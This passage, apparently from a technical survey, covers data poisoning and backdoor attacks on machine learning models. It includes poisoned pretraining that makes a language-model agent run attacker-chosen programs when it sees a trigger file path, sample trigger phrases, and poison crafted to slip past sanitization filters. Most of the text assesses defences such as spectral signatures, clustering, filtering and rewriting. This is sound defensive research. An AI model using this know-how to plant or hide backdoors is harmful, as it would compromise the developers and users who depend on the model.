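Clean data has more effect when the model sees it after the poison. Souly and colleagues continued to train their backdoored Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. In one test it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each drop took much longer than the last. The rate of decline also depended on how the team had spread the poison through the earlier batches, but the team had too few cases to find a rule.

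Soon after the poisoning, some models also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data quickly removed this reaction but left much of the backdoor in place. This helps the attacker because fewer inputs might then expose the backdoor by accident.

In the Llama experiments, the researchers put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean samples, which reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. A similar amount of clean data had made little difference when mixed with the poison. Developers cannot put the poison first in pretraining without knowing where it is, but clean fine-tuning always comes after pretraining and can repair the model.

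### From gibberish to harmful actions

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues tested only a backdoor that produced gibberish, which they chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 trained on about 23 times as much data as their largest model did. They put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, so an attacker on the web would have to plant more than 250 if the developer's filters removed some of them. They also left open whether complicated behaviour needs more poison, and whether such backdoors survive realistic fine-tuning. In a small test, fine-tuning that targeted the switch to German almost eliminated it from Pythia.

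In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model, using only clean data, into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program the attacker had chosen.

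The backdoor survived in the 4-billion-parameter agent, which issued the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a certain company name. A prompt counted as a success if any of the agent's 32 attempts contained the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

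The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. It was 10.5% when a rare string of symbols replaced the file path and the amount of poisoned data stayed the same. An estimate of how many poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore applies only to the trigger and behaviour tested.

Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern only for the attack that reveals private instructions. Neither study suggests that size protects a model, but their largest models had 4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

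Hu and colleagues did not test whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant, because all their models trained on the same amount of data. Their main result also took 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens, or 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When they reduced the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model stayed above zero. This suggests that a harmful backdoor can survive fine-tuning with roughly as much poison as Souly and colleagues used, though a rate above zero is a much lower standard than reliable success.

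### Poisoning outside the laboratory

So far, researchers have demonstrated poisoning attacks on their own copies of datasets or models. Carlini and colleagues also searched for real attacks by looking for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different pictures.

In a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, for which the researchers still had the originals, one domain fitted the description. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more domains, but these still belonged to their original owners, who had only saved the pictures in a different form. In LAION-400M, the researchers examined a few thousand domains with altered pictures and found none that appeared malicious. At the time, they knew of no real poisoning attack on a web-scale dataset.

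This search covered one attack method on two image datasets, and the LAION-400M downloads it used dated from 2022 at the latest. It did not cover text, fine-tuning data or later events, so it cannot rule out that such an attack has taken place.

People do use the same methods for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues cite criminals who buy expired domains to spread malware or steal data. Vandals often make malicious edits to Wikipedia, and some of those edits probably end up in training sets, but they count as data poisoning only if the vandal meant to change a model's behaviour.

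To confirm that an attack had worked, an investigator who found planted documents online would still have to show that a developer trained a model on them and that they caused the model's behaviour. The most direct test of the cause would be to retrain the model without the suspect documents, which only an organisation with the original data and enough computing power could do.

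## Finding and removing bad data before training

Adding clean data does little to weaken an attack that uses a few hundred poisoned documents, so a developer has to find and remove those documents to stop it. Checksums and records of origin can show whether anyone has altered a sample since its publisher recorded it. Anomaly detection looks for samples unlike the rest, and influence tests measure whether a sample makes the trained model worse. Anomaly detection may catch a picture that was already bad when its checksum was recorded, and a checksum catches a later swap even if the new picture looks normal.

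### Checksums and records of origin

A checksum is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Security engineers use a kind called a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel or letter changes.

If an image dataset is published as a list of web addresses, its publisher can record a checksum of each picture next to its address. A developer who later downloads the picture calculates the checksum again and discards the picture if the two differ. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can still serve a different picture, but this check keeps it out of the training set. OWASP considers hashing dataset entries essential. The developer has to get the list itself from a trusted source, since anyone who can edit the addresses can also edit the checksums.

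The checksum check also rejects harmless changes. If a website shrinks its pictures or saves them in another format, their checksums change and the developer loses good data. Carlini and colleagues found two such domains while searching for real attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) warns that checksums and digital signatures only compare data with its source. They do not detect changes made before publication. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia article minutes before software copies it, the publisher calculates the checksum from the edited copy, and every later download matches. Checksums also cannot detect a label that a contractor falsified or a web page that an attacker wrote from scratch.

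Fuller records would help with some of these cases. The Australian Signals Directorate describes methods still in development that would record every change to a dataset since its creation and who held it at each stage. A developer who learned that a labelling company had employed a saboteur could then remove everything the company had handled. The records would not show which changes were malicious, so somebody would still have to discover the saboteur. The agency also states that attackers are already poisoning training data and cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims, but it gives no example of an attack.

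### Spectral signatures

To find data that was bad from the start, a developer has to examine the samples themselves. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to do this for image classifiers. In one of their tests, the pictures labelled "cat" included some cars, each with a single brown pixel as the trigger. Comparing the raw pictures does not separate the two groups, because ordinary cat pictures differ from each other by much more than a pixel. But a network that trains on these pictures learns to rely on the brown pixel, so the pixel has a large effect on its internal calculations. The method uses this effect:

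1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run all $n$ samples with one label through the network. For each sample $x_i$, record its representation $R(x_i)$, which is the list of numbers that one of the later layers produces.
3. Calculate the average representation $\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} R(x_i)$ and subtract it from each one, so that the representations are centred on zero.
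4. Find the direction $v$ in which the centred representations vary most. (In the language of linear algebra, this is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has them as its rows.)
5. Give each sample the score $\tau_i = \left((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\right)^2$, which is high if the sample lies far from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores. A developer who expects at most $k$ poisoned samples removes $1.5k$.
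7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The direction of greatest variance is useful for finding poisoned samples because a group of them some distance from the clean samples increases the variance along the line between the two groups.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 small training pictures for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned pictures of cars in the training set, the network classified 83.3% of marked cars as cats. The method removed all but 24 of the poisoned pictures, and the retrained network misclassified only 0.2% of marked cars as cats, compared with 0.1% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. In their worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between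 92% and 93%. A filter can succeed without finding every poisoned sample, as long as too few remain to create the backdoor.

The method removes a lot of harmless data. If a developer expects up to 250 poisoned pictures and does not know which label they carry, the method removes 375 pictures from each of the ten labels, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 are clean. The developer also has to train the model twice and guess the maximum number of poisoned samples.

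The theory behind the method suggests that it suits small datasets better than large ones. Tran and colleagues proved that it can separate the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. At a share of 5%, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart. For 250 samples among 100 million, they have to be about 1,550 apart. The method may work with less, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and nobody tried to make the constant 6 as small as possible. Still, the guarantee weakens as the poisoned share falls, so a developer who adds clean data to dilute the poison may also make it harder to find.

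### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also begin by training a network on the untrusted data. They record the activations (outputs) of its last hidden layer for every sample, group the samples by label and reduce each sample's activations to a few numbers. They then use k-means, a standard algorithm, to split each group into two clusters. A poisoned network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a Post-it note as "speed limit", but it reaches that answer in different ways, so the activations differ. In the experiments, poisoned and legitimate samples ended up in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

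The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean data tended to split into clusters of similar size, whereas poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster. The developer can also use the silhouette score to measure how sharply the clusters separate. A slower option is to train another network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the pictures in that cluster. If it classifies most of the pictures labeled as speed-limit signs as stop signs, somebody probably falsified the labels.

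A person can then quickly check the result by looking at a mosaic of the pictures in one cluster. For the road signs, the mosaic clearly showed stop signs with Post-it notes. The approach also separated film reviews that Chen and colleagues had poisoned by adding a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelling them negative.

Activation clustering works less well with subtle triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), when the trigger is a single pixel, the representations of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images overlap too much for clustering to separate them.

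### Reject on Negative Impact and TRIM

The most direct way to test whether a sample is harmful is to train the model with and without it. In a method called Reject on Negative Impact, the developer compares the two models' accuracy on held-out examples and rejects the sample if it lowers accuracy by more than a set amount. This should catch sabotage such as the 2008 spam-filter attack, which causes errors on ordinary test messages.

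*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found the test generally effective against attacks that raise a classifier's overall error rate. But the test missed most poisoned samples that did little measurable damage, and an attacker with only one target can craft such samples. A version that accounted for the attacker's target caught more of them but still missed most.

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of test is unsuitable for finding backdoors in large networks because the developer would have to retrain the network roughly once for each sample, and because the comparison uses ordinary test inputs, which do not reveal a backdoor.

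TRIM avoids testing every sample separately. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced it for regression models, which predict a number such as a house price. The developer fits a model to a random part of the data, keeps the $n$ points whose prices it predicts best, fits the model again to those points and repeats this until the result settles. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{\theta,\; I:\, |I| = n} \mathcal{L}(D^{I}, \theta)$$

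which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ and the set $I$ of $n$ points together so that the loss is as small as possible. Some poisoned points may survive, but only those close to the legitimate ones, which do little damage to a model of this kind.

The developer has to choose $n$, the number of points TRIM keeps. If 100 of 1,100 points are poisoned, the right choice is 1,000, but a real developer would not know how many are poisoned. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates of the poisoned share from zero to 10% and found that its success depends heavily on a correct estimate. Predictions get worse if the estimate is too low, because poison stays in the data, and also if it is too high, because TRIM removes good points, possibly including some that the model needs.

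### False alarms among 100 million documents

Suppose that an attacker has planted 250 documents in a collection of 100 million, and that a detector finds all of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents, which sounds like a low rate. The developer receives

$$250 + 0.001 \times 99{,}999{,}750 \approx 100{,}250$$

flagged documents, of which only about one in 400 is poisoned. At one minute per document, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read them.

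The developer could instead delete everything the detector flags, which would remove only 0.1% of the data. But if the detector looks for unusual documents, the deleted ones might mostly be in rare dialects or on specialised subjects. The developer would also not learn whether anyone had planted poisoned data, or who did it.

If the developer deletes flagged documents without reading them, the share of poisoned documents the detector catches matters more than its false alarms. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. Catching 60% might therefore be enough against an attacker who plants 250, since 100 would remain. But an attacker who expects the detector can plant more. If they plant 2,500, a detector that catches 90% would still leave 250 in the training set.

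### Triggers that look like ordinary features

This calculation assumes that a detector can recognise poison at all. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature of the data without further assumptions. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the correct label "cat". A network trained on these pictures was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so there is no obvious reason for a filter to reject it.

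They also found a trigger in a dataset that nobody had altered. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". An earlier study they cite found that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify an image as a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural triggers like these. The method could not separate samples with the trigger from clean ones, and it rated many clean sets as more suspicious than sets that contained triggers.

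Every defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisoned samples form a separate group inside the network. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean ones, but a poisoned picture with a correct label may well help.

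Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average performance on samples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training samples have that feature. The strength of the feature is then

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

or the effect of one more such sample. A working trigger must be strong at some value of $k$, because the model does not respond to it without poisoned samples and does respond once it has trained on all of them. If some natural feature is even stronger, the attacker could have used that feature as a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

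They estimated the strengths by training 100,000 small networks for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the samples that appeared to share the strongest feature, usually 10% of the dataset, and compared the result with older filters. The table shows accuracy on pictures with the trigger for four of their eight attacks, so a high figure means the defence worked. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 87% without a defence.

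| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Removing the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% poisoned | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% poisoned | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% poisoned | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, 5% poisoned | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Spectral signatures did much worse against false labels here than in the original tests. The reason is unclear, because the attacks used more poison (1.5% of CIFAR-10, or 750 pictures) and Khaddaj and colleagues also wrote their own version of the method. Their assumption also failed at first for the attack in the second row. There was so much poison that half of it had the same effect as all of it, so the measured strength was almost zero until they trained the networks on smaller samples. Training 100,000 networks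 is possible only when each one is very small.

A filter that examines only the training samples may have no basis for deciding whether to remove an unusual group, such as pictures of cats in hats. Records of where the samples came from can help in these cases. For example, they could show that one contributor supplied all the pictures of cats in hats, which is evidence the filter could not get from the pictures themselves.

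### Poison that avoids the filter

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design poison to pass it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this against five filters on linear classifiers, which are simple models that add up weighted features of the input. Two filters removed samples that were too far from the average of their class, and a third removed samples with no close neighbours. The fourth removed samples that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fifth removed samples that a model trained on all of the data got badly wrong.

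The five filters stopped every existing attack the team tried. The team then designed new attacks that got past all five with 3% poisoned data. The error rate of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%.

The researchers placed many poisoned samples close together so that each looked normal to a filter that checks for near neighbours. For filters based on averages, they calculated which samples would do the most damage while staying within the filter's limits. They also made poisoned samples that the finished model fitted well, which undermines any defence that keeps the samples with the lowest loss, as TRIM does.

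Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Their attacks sabotaged simple models, so the figures do not carry over to backdoors in large networks. But *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a similar failure for such backdoors. Its poisoned pictures had no visible trigger and no false labels. Each test used 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, and spectral signatures flagged 135. In most tests, none of the flagged pictures were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones.

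### Filters for language-model data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both compare samples with the same label, but pretraining text has no labels. Both also need a model that has already trained on the suspect data. For a large language model, this could double the cost of training unless a smaller model's representations were good enough.

The methods are easier to apply to smaller models that classify text or code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. All the attacks it examined reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned, and it describes an effective defence as urgently needed.

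Developers of leading language models use filters to remove harmful subjects from their pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies mentioned such filters, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. The public evidence on filtering comes from researchers who train their own models.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

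Dangerous knowledge is easier to filter out than poisoned data. A classifier can recognise a paper on how viruses become more infectious because the paper is openly about that subject, whereas a poisoner tries to make documents look ordinary. Filtering out dangerous knowledge also guards against a different person, a later user who wants the model's help to do harm.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect models that anyone can download and retrain. They built a filter with two stages:

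- Software checked every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. About 91% of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the dataset.
- A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, judged the rest. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For the filtered models, it removed every document that the word list caught from the pretraining data, which was 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage, one version used only the word list and removed 9.36% of the documents, while another also used the classifier and removed 4.96%. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. It found no loss of general knowledge on standard tests, but warns that these tests could miss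 other effects.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that does not show the options together. On the ordinary multiple-choice version, filtering helped less than circuit breaking, a post-training control that disrupts how a model processes harmful text.

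Filtering withstood tampering better than post-training safeguards did. The filtered models resisted throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly removed the effect of circuit breaking but had no such effect on the filtered models. A company that adapts a downloaded model could therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident. These results are good evidence that keeping knowledge out of a model works better than suppressing it afterwards.

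An attacker could easily continue the fine-tuning for longer, since it took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect that finding good training text would be harder, and that it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

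Filtering also doesn't seem to work for every kind of bad behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

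Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model can learn from short passages (GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases in mostly English documents), and deleting the whole document wastes the harmless text around them. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Token filtering left their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering left it only as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions,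 which had been in doubt because refusal might have required understanding the subject.

Any such filter depends on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which the training algorithm steers what the model learns from harmful examples into a specific group of parameters, which the developer can then remove. What the model learns from harmful examples that the developer failed to label also partly ends up in those parameters. The paper cites work in which this method succeeded with only half of the harmful samples identified, a level at which filtering fails. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about filtering. They found that even a poor classifier can be highly effective if the developer sets it to remove more text and has enough computing power to train on what remains.

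## Distorting training data to break hidden triggers

In data distortion, the developer alters every untrusted sample by adding noise, smoothing, cropping or rewriting, to spoil any hidden trigger before the model can learn it. Unlike filtering, this doesn't require working out which samples are poisoned.

Distortion works best when it disrupts the trigger but preserves the features the model needs for its real task. A model learns the yellow-square backdoor because the same square appears repeatedly with the same false label. If distortion removes the square from most pictures, or makes it look different each time, the model has less of a pattern to learn. A stop sign is still red and eight-sided after slight blurring or cropping at the edge, so the model can still learn to recognise signs.

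OWASP notes that distorting data for privacy can also weaken data poisoning, but the two uses need different tests. For privacy, developers must check that nobody can recover the personal details, and for security, that the trigger has no effect on the trained model. The two goals overlap most when a developer deletes a whole input field. For example, a bank that trains a fraud detector without the free-text field on each payment holds less personal data, and an attacker can no longer hide a trigger phrase in that field.

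### Noise, smoothing, compression and cropping

Random noise changes every pixel slightly. It can mask a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, but a bright square remains visible.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. If the trigger is a single brown pixel, averaging over three-by-three blocks reduces its contrast to a ninth. A trigger several pixels wide keeps much more of its contrast.

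JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, so it can damage triggers made of such detail. But *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a 2026 paper on image backdoors, assumes that any trigger meant for realistic use survives compression and resizing. The assumption is reasonable, since a trigger such as a sticker on a road sign has to work when photographed by an ordinary camera.

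Random cropping, flipping and rotation move the trigger, which can stop a backdoor that depends on the trigger's position, but attackers can plan for this. *SFIBA* (2025) describes an attack that hides triggers for different wrong labels in different parts of the picture, with a gap around each to keep these distortions from moving one trigger into another's area.

### Mixing pictures together

Stronger distortions combine several training pictures. In mixup, the developer blends two pictures, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

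$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

In CutMix, the developer cuts a random rectangle out of one picture and fills the hole with the same part of another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j$$

Here $M$ is a mask that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The labels again mix in proportion to the area taken from each picture. A simpler method, cutout, leaves the rectangle black and keeps the original label.

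In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10. They put a 4×4-pixel patch on training pictures from one class, without changing the labels, then measured how often the patch made the network assign pictures of another class to that one. When every training picture in the class had the patch, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defence, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix.

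Those figures were averages of only four runs. The same group repeated the experiment with 20 runs, as Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*, reported:

| Training method | Attack success, 10% of the class patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, whole class patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.6% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
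| CutMix | 7.0% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

CutMix often removes the patch or cuts it apart, so the network trains on images of the class without an intact patch and has to learn what the class itself looks like. This also explains why clean accuracy rises. Mixup keeps the whole patch at reduced strength and lowers the label's weight with it, so the patch still reliably predicts the class.

CutMix lowered the success rate of a clean-label backdoor from 65% to 15% and of a hidden-trigger backdoor from 60% to 10%. In the same tests, spectral signatures and activation clustering left both attacks with success rates of 45% or more.

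The group also tested Witches' Brew, a triggerless attack that makes barely visible changes to training pictures so that the network misclassifies one chosen picture. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepares the poison on a network trained with the same distortion as the victim's. The table gives the 2020 results for networks trained from scratch. MaxUp, in the last row, makes several cutout versions of each picture and trains on whichever one the network gets most wrong.

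| Training method | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup of two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

CutMix protects against patches without a loss of accuracy, as the 2020 paper's title claims. But the two methods that worked best against Witches' Brew lowered accuracy by about five and six percentage points, and an attacker who knew about the four-picture mixup raised the success rate from 5% to 55%. The success rates are also rough, because with only 20 runs, each run changes the rate by five points. That may be why CutMix seems to do better against the stronger attacker.

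In the 2021 paper, mixup of four images lowered the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack on ImageNet from 90% to 30% across ten runs. The paper tested only image classifiers, and only the Witches' Brew tests included an attacker who adapted to the defense. An attacker who expected CutMix could, for instance, repeat a patch in all four corners so that one copy usually survives.

### Distorting text

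Text is harder than images to distort without changing its meaning. Slightly changing one pixel barely affects a photograph, but changing one letter can produce a different word, and deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. To distort text, developers can remove odd words, substitute synonyms or have a language model paraphrase the whole sample.

Which method works depends on the trigger. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, used four kinds: the rare token "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, a particular grammatical structure, and the writing style of a particular language model. They also tested ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, on prompts to a finished model. That use is a runtime control, but the results suggest how well deleting words can disrupt each trigger. For a backdoor that made a Llama 2 model abusive, ONION cut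 the attack success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was "cf". With the grammatical trigger, the rate fell only from 96.3% to 86.6%, since no single word was out of place.

Paraphrasing can change grammar and fixed phrases as well as odd words. It can also change the planted answer, and a backdoor needs both that answer and the trigger in the training data.

### Rewriting the data before fine-tuning

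Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting as a training-time control for language models. Their method, open-book benign rewriting, treats each training sample as follows:

1. Software searches a collection of harmless text for the three passages most similar to the sample.
2. A language model receives those passages as examples, together with the sample and an instruction to remove any malicious intent.
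3. The model's rewritten version replaces the original in the training set.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 800 samples each, half of them poisoned. The five attacks used fixed phrases such as "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024", alone or in combination, to make the model comply with harmful requests. An attack counted as successful when the model did not refuse a request that contained the trigger. The table gives averages over all models and attacks.

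| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% |
| Open-book rewriting | Rewrites the data with harmless examples as a guide | 30.7% |
| Closed-book rewriting | Rewrites the data with the safety instruction alone | 40.2% |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the data with no mention of safety | 41.0% |
| Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | Rewrites the data with a general security instruction | 42.9% |
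| CleanGen | Checks the model's output as it writes | 49.0% |
| Decoding | Tries different degrees of randomness in the output | 67.1% |
| CROW | Changes the fine-tuning algorithm | 68.6% |
| Quantisation | Stores the parameters less precisely | 71.5% |

The paper's headline 51% improvement over existing defences is the average relative reduction compared with the last four rows, not a fall of 51 percentage points. Plain paraphrasing achieves most of the benefit. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely, but they assume that such examples make the rewriting model favour harmless text. Their proof does not establish how much more likely a harmless rewrite becomes, or whether the trigger disappears.

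The remaining 30.7% is still high, and the rate for the largest model was 44.6%. Some of this may not be due to the backdoor. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and the paper gives no rate for models fine-tuned only on clean data. None of the attackers knew about the rewriting, so the results do not show how well it would withstand an attack designed to get around it.

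In a separate test without triggers, the researchers mixed 2% harmful examples into 5,000 samples. The fine-tuned models then complied with 57% to 76% of harmful requests. Open-book rewriting lowered that rate to between 26% and 35%, while plain paraphrasing did not reduce it for the two Llama models.

To measure how rewriting affects quality, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote a clean instruction dataset, fine-tuned the four models on the result and gave them seven standard tests. With open-book rewriting, average scores stayed level or rose by up to 2.4% compared with training on the original text. These general tests might not reveal the loss of a drug dose or a contract clause. The rewriting model could write at most 256 tokens per sample, too few for many documents.

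Rewriting added about a minute to a job that otherwise took less than five minutes. At 256 tokens per sample, one graphics processor rewrote at most about 3,000 tokens a second. Rewriting the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining data at that speed would take one processor more than 60 years, or 1,000 processors about three weeks. The method therefore adds little computation to fine-tuning but a substantial amount to pretraining.

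### Adding harmless triggers

Kim and Lee take a different approach, in which the developer plants backdoors of their own. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, after poisoning 20% of it to make the models abusive or make them refuse ordinary requests. The defence has two stages:

1. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds four harmless triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the samples. The paired answer is a string of random words. The model is meant to learn one general response to odd triggers that covers both the developer's and the attacker's.
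2. After fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on 128 clean samples and copies of them that contain the harmless triggers. This teaches the model to answer normally in spite of a trigger.

The loss for the second stage is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a clean instruction $x$ with the right answer $y$. In the second, $x_d$ is the same instruction with a harmless trigger, and $y_d$ is the string of random words. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the second term's weight. The loss falls as the right answer becomes more likely than the random words.

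On its own, the second stage would be a post-training control, but it depends on the triggers planted in the first stage, so the developer has to prepare the defence before the model learns the poisoned data.

The attack success rate fell to 3.7% or less in every main test, from more than 80% in many of them. Fine-tuning on the 128 clean samples alone left the rate at 80% or more for three of the four triggers in the Llama 2 model that the attack had made abusive. The defence also worked when the trigger was a natural phrase, "As my personal assistant,". Clean accuracy fell in some cases. For Qwen3-8B, it was between 76.6% and 88.9%, compared with 90.4% for a model trained without poison.

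These results look much better than those for rewriting, but the two papers used different attacks, proportions of poisoned data and measures of success. The defence is also sensitive to its settings. When the researchers used six harmless triggers instead of four on a smaller model, the "cf" attack succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any defence. They suspect that the model had learned to respond to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger cannot easily check whether the chosen settings helped or did harm. Kim and Lee also did not test the defence against several attackers at once.

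### Triggers that survive

Distortion has little effect on a trigger based on meaning. A blurred picture of a cat in a hat still shows the hat, and a paraphrased question about Ronald Reagan is still about him. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes defences that generate counterexamples during fine-tuning. For the hat trigger, these might be pictures of dogs in hats. The survey reports good results but notes that these methods need extra knowledge or computing power, and can be less effective when an attacker hides the trigger in ordinary variation.

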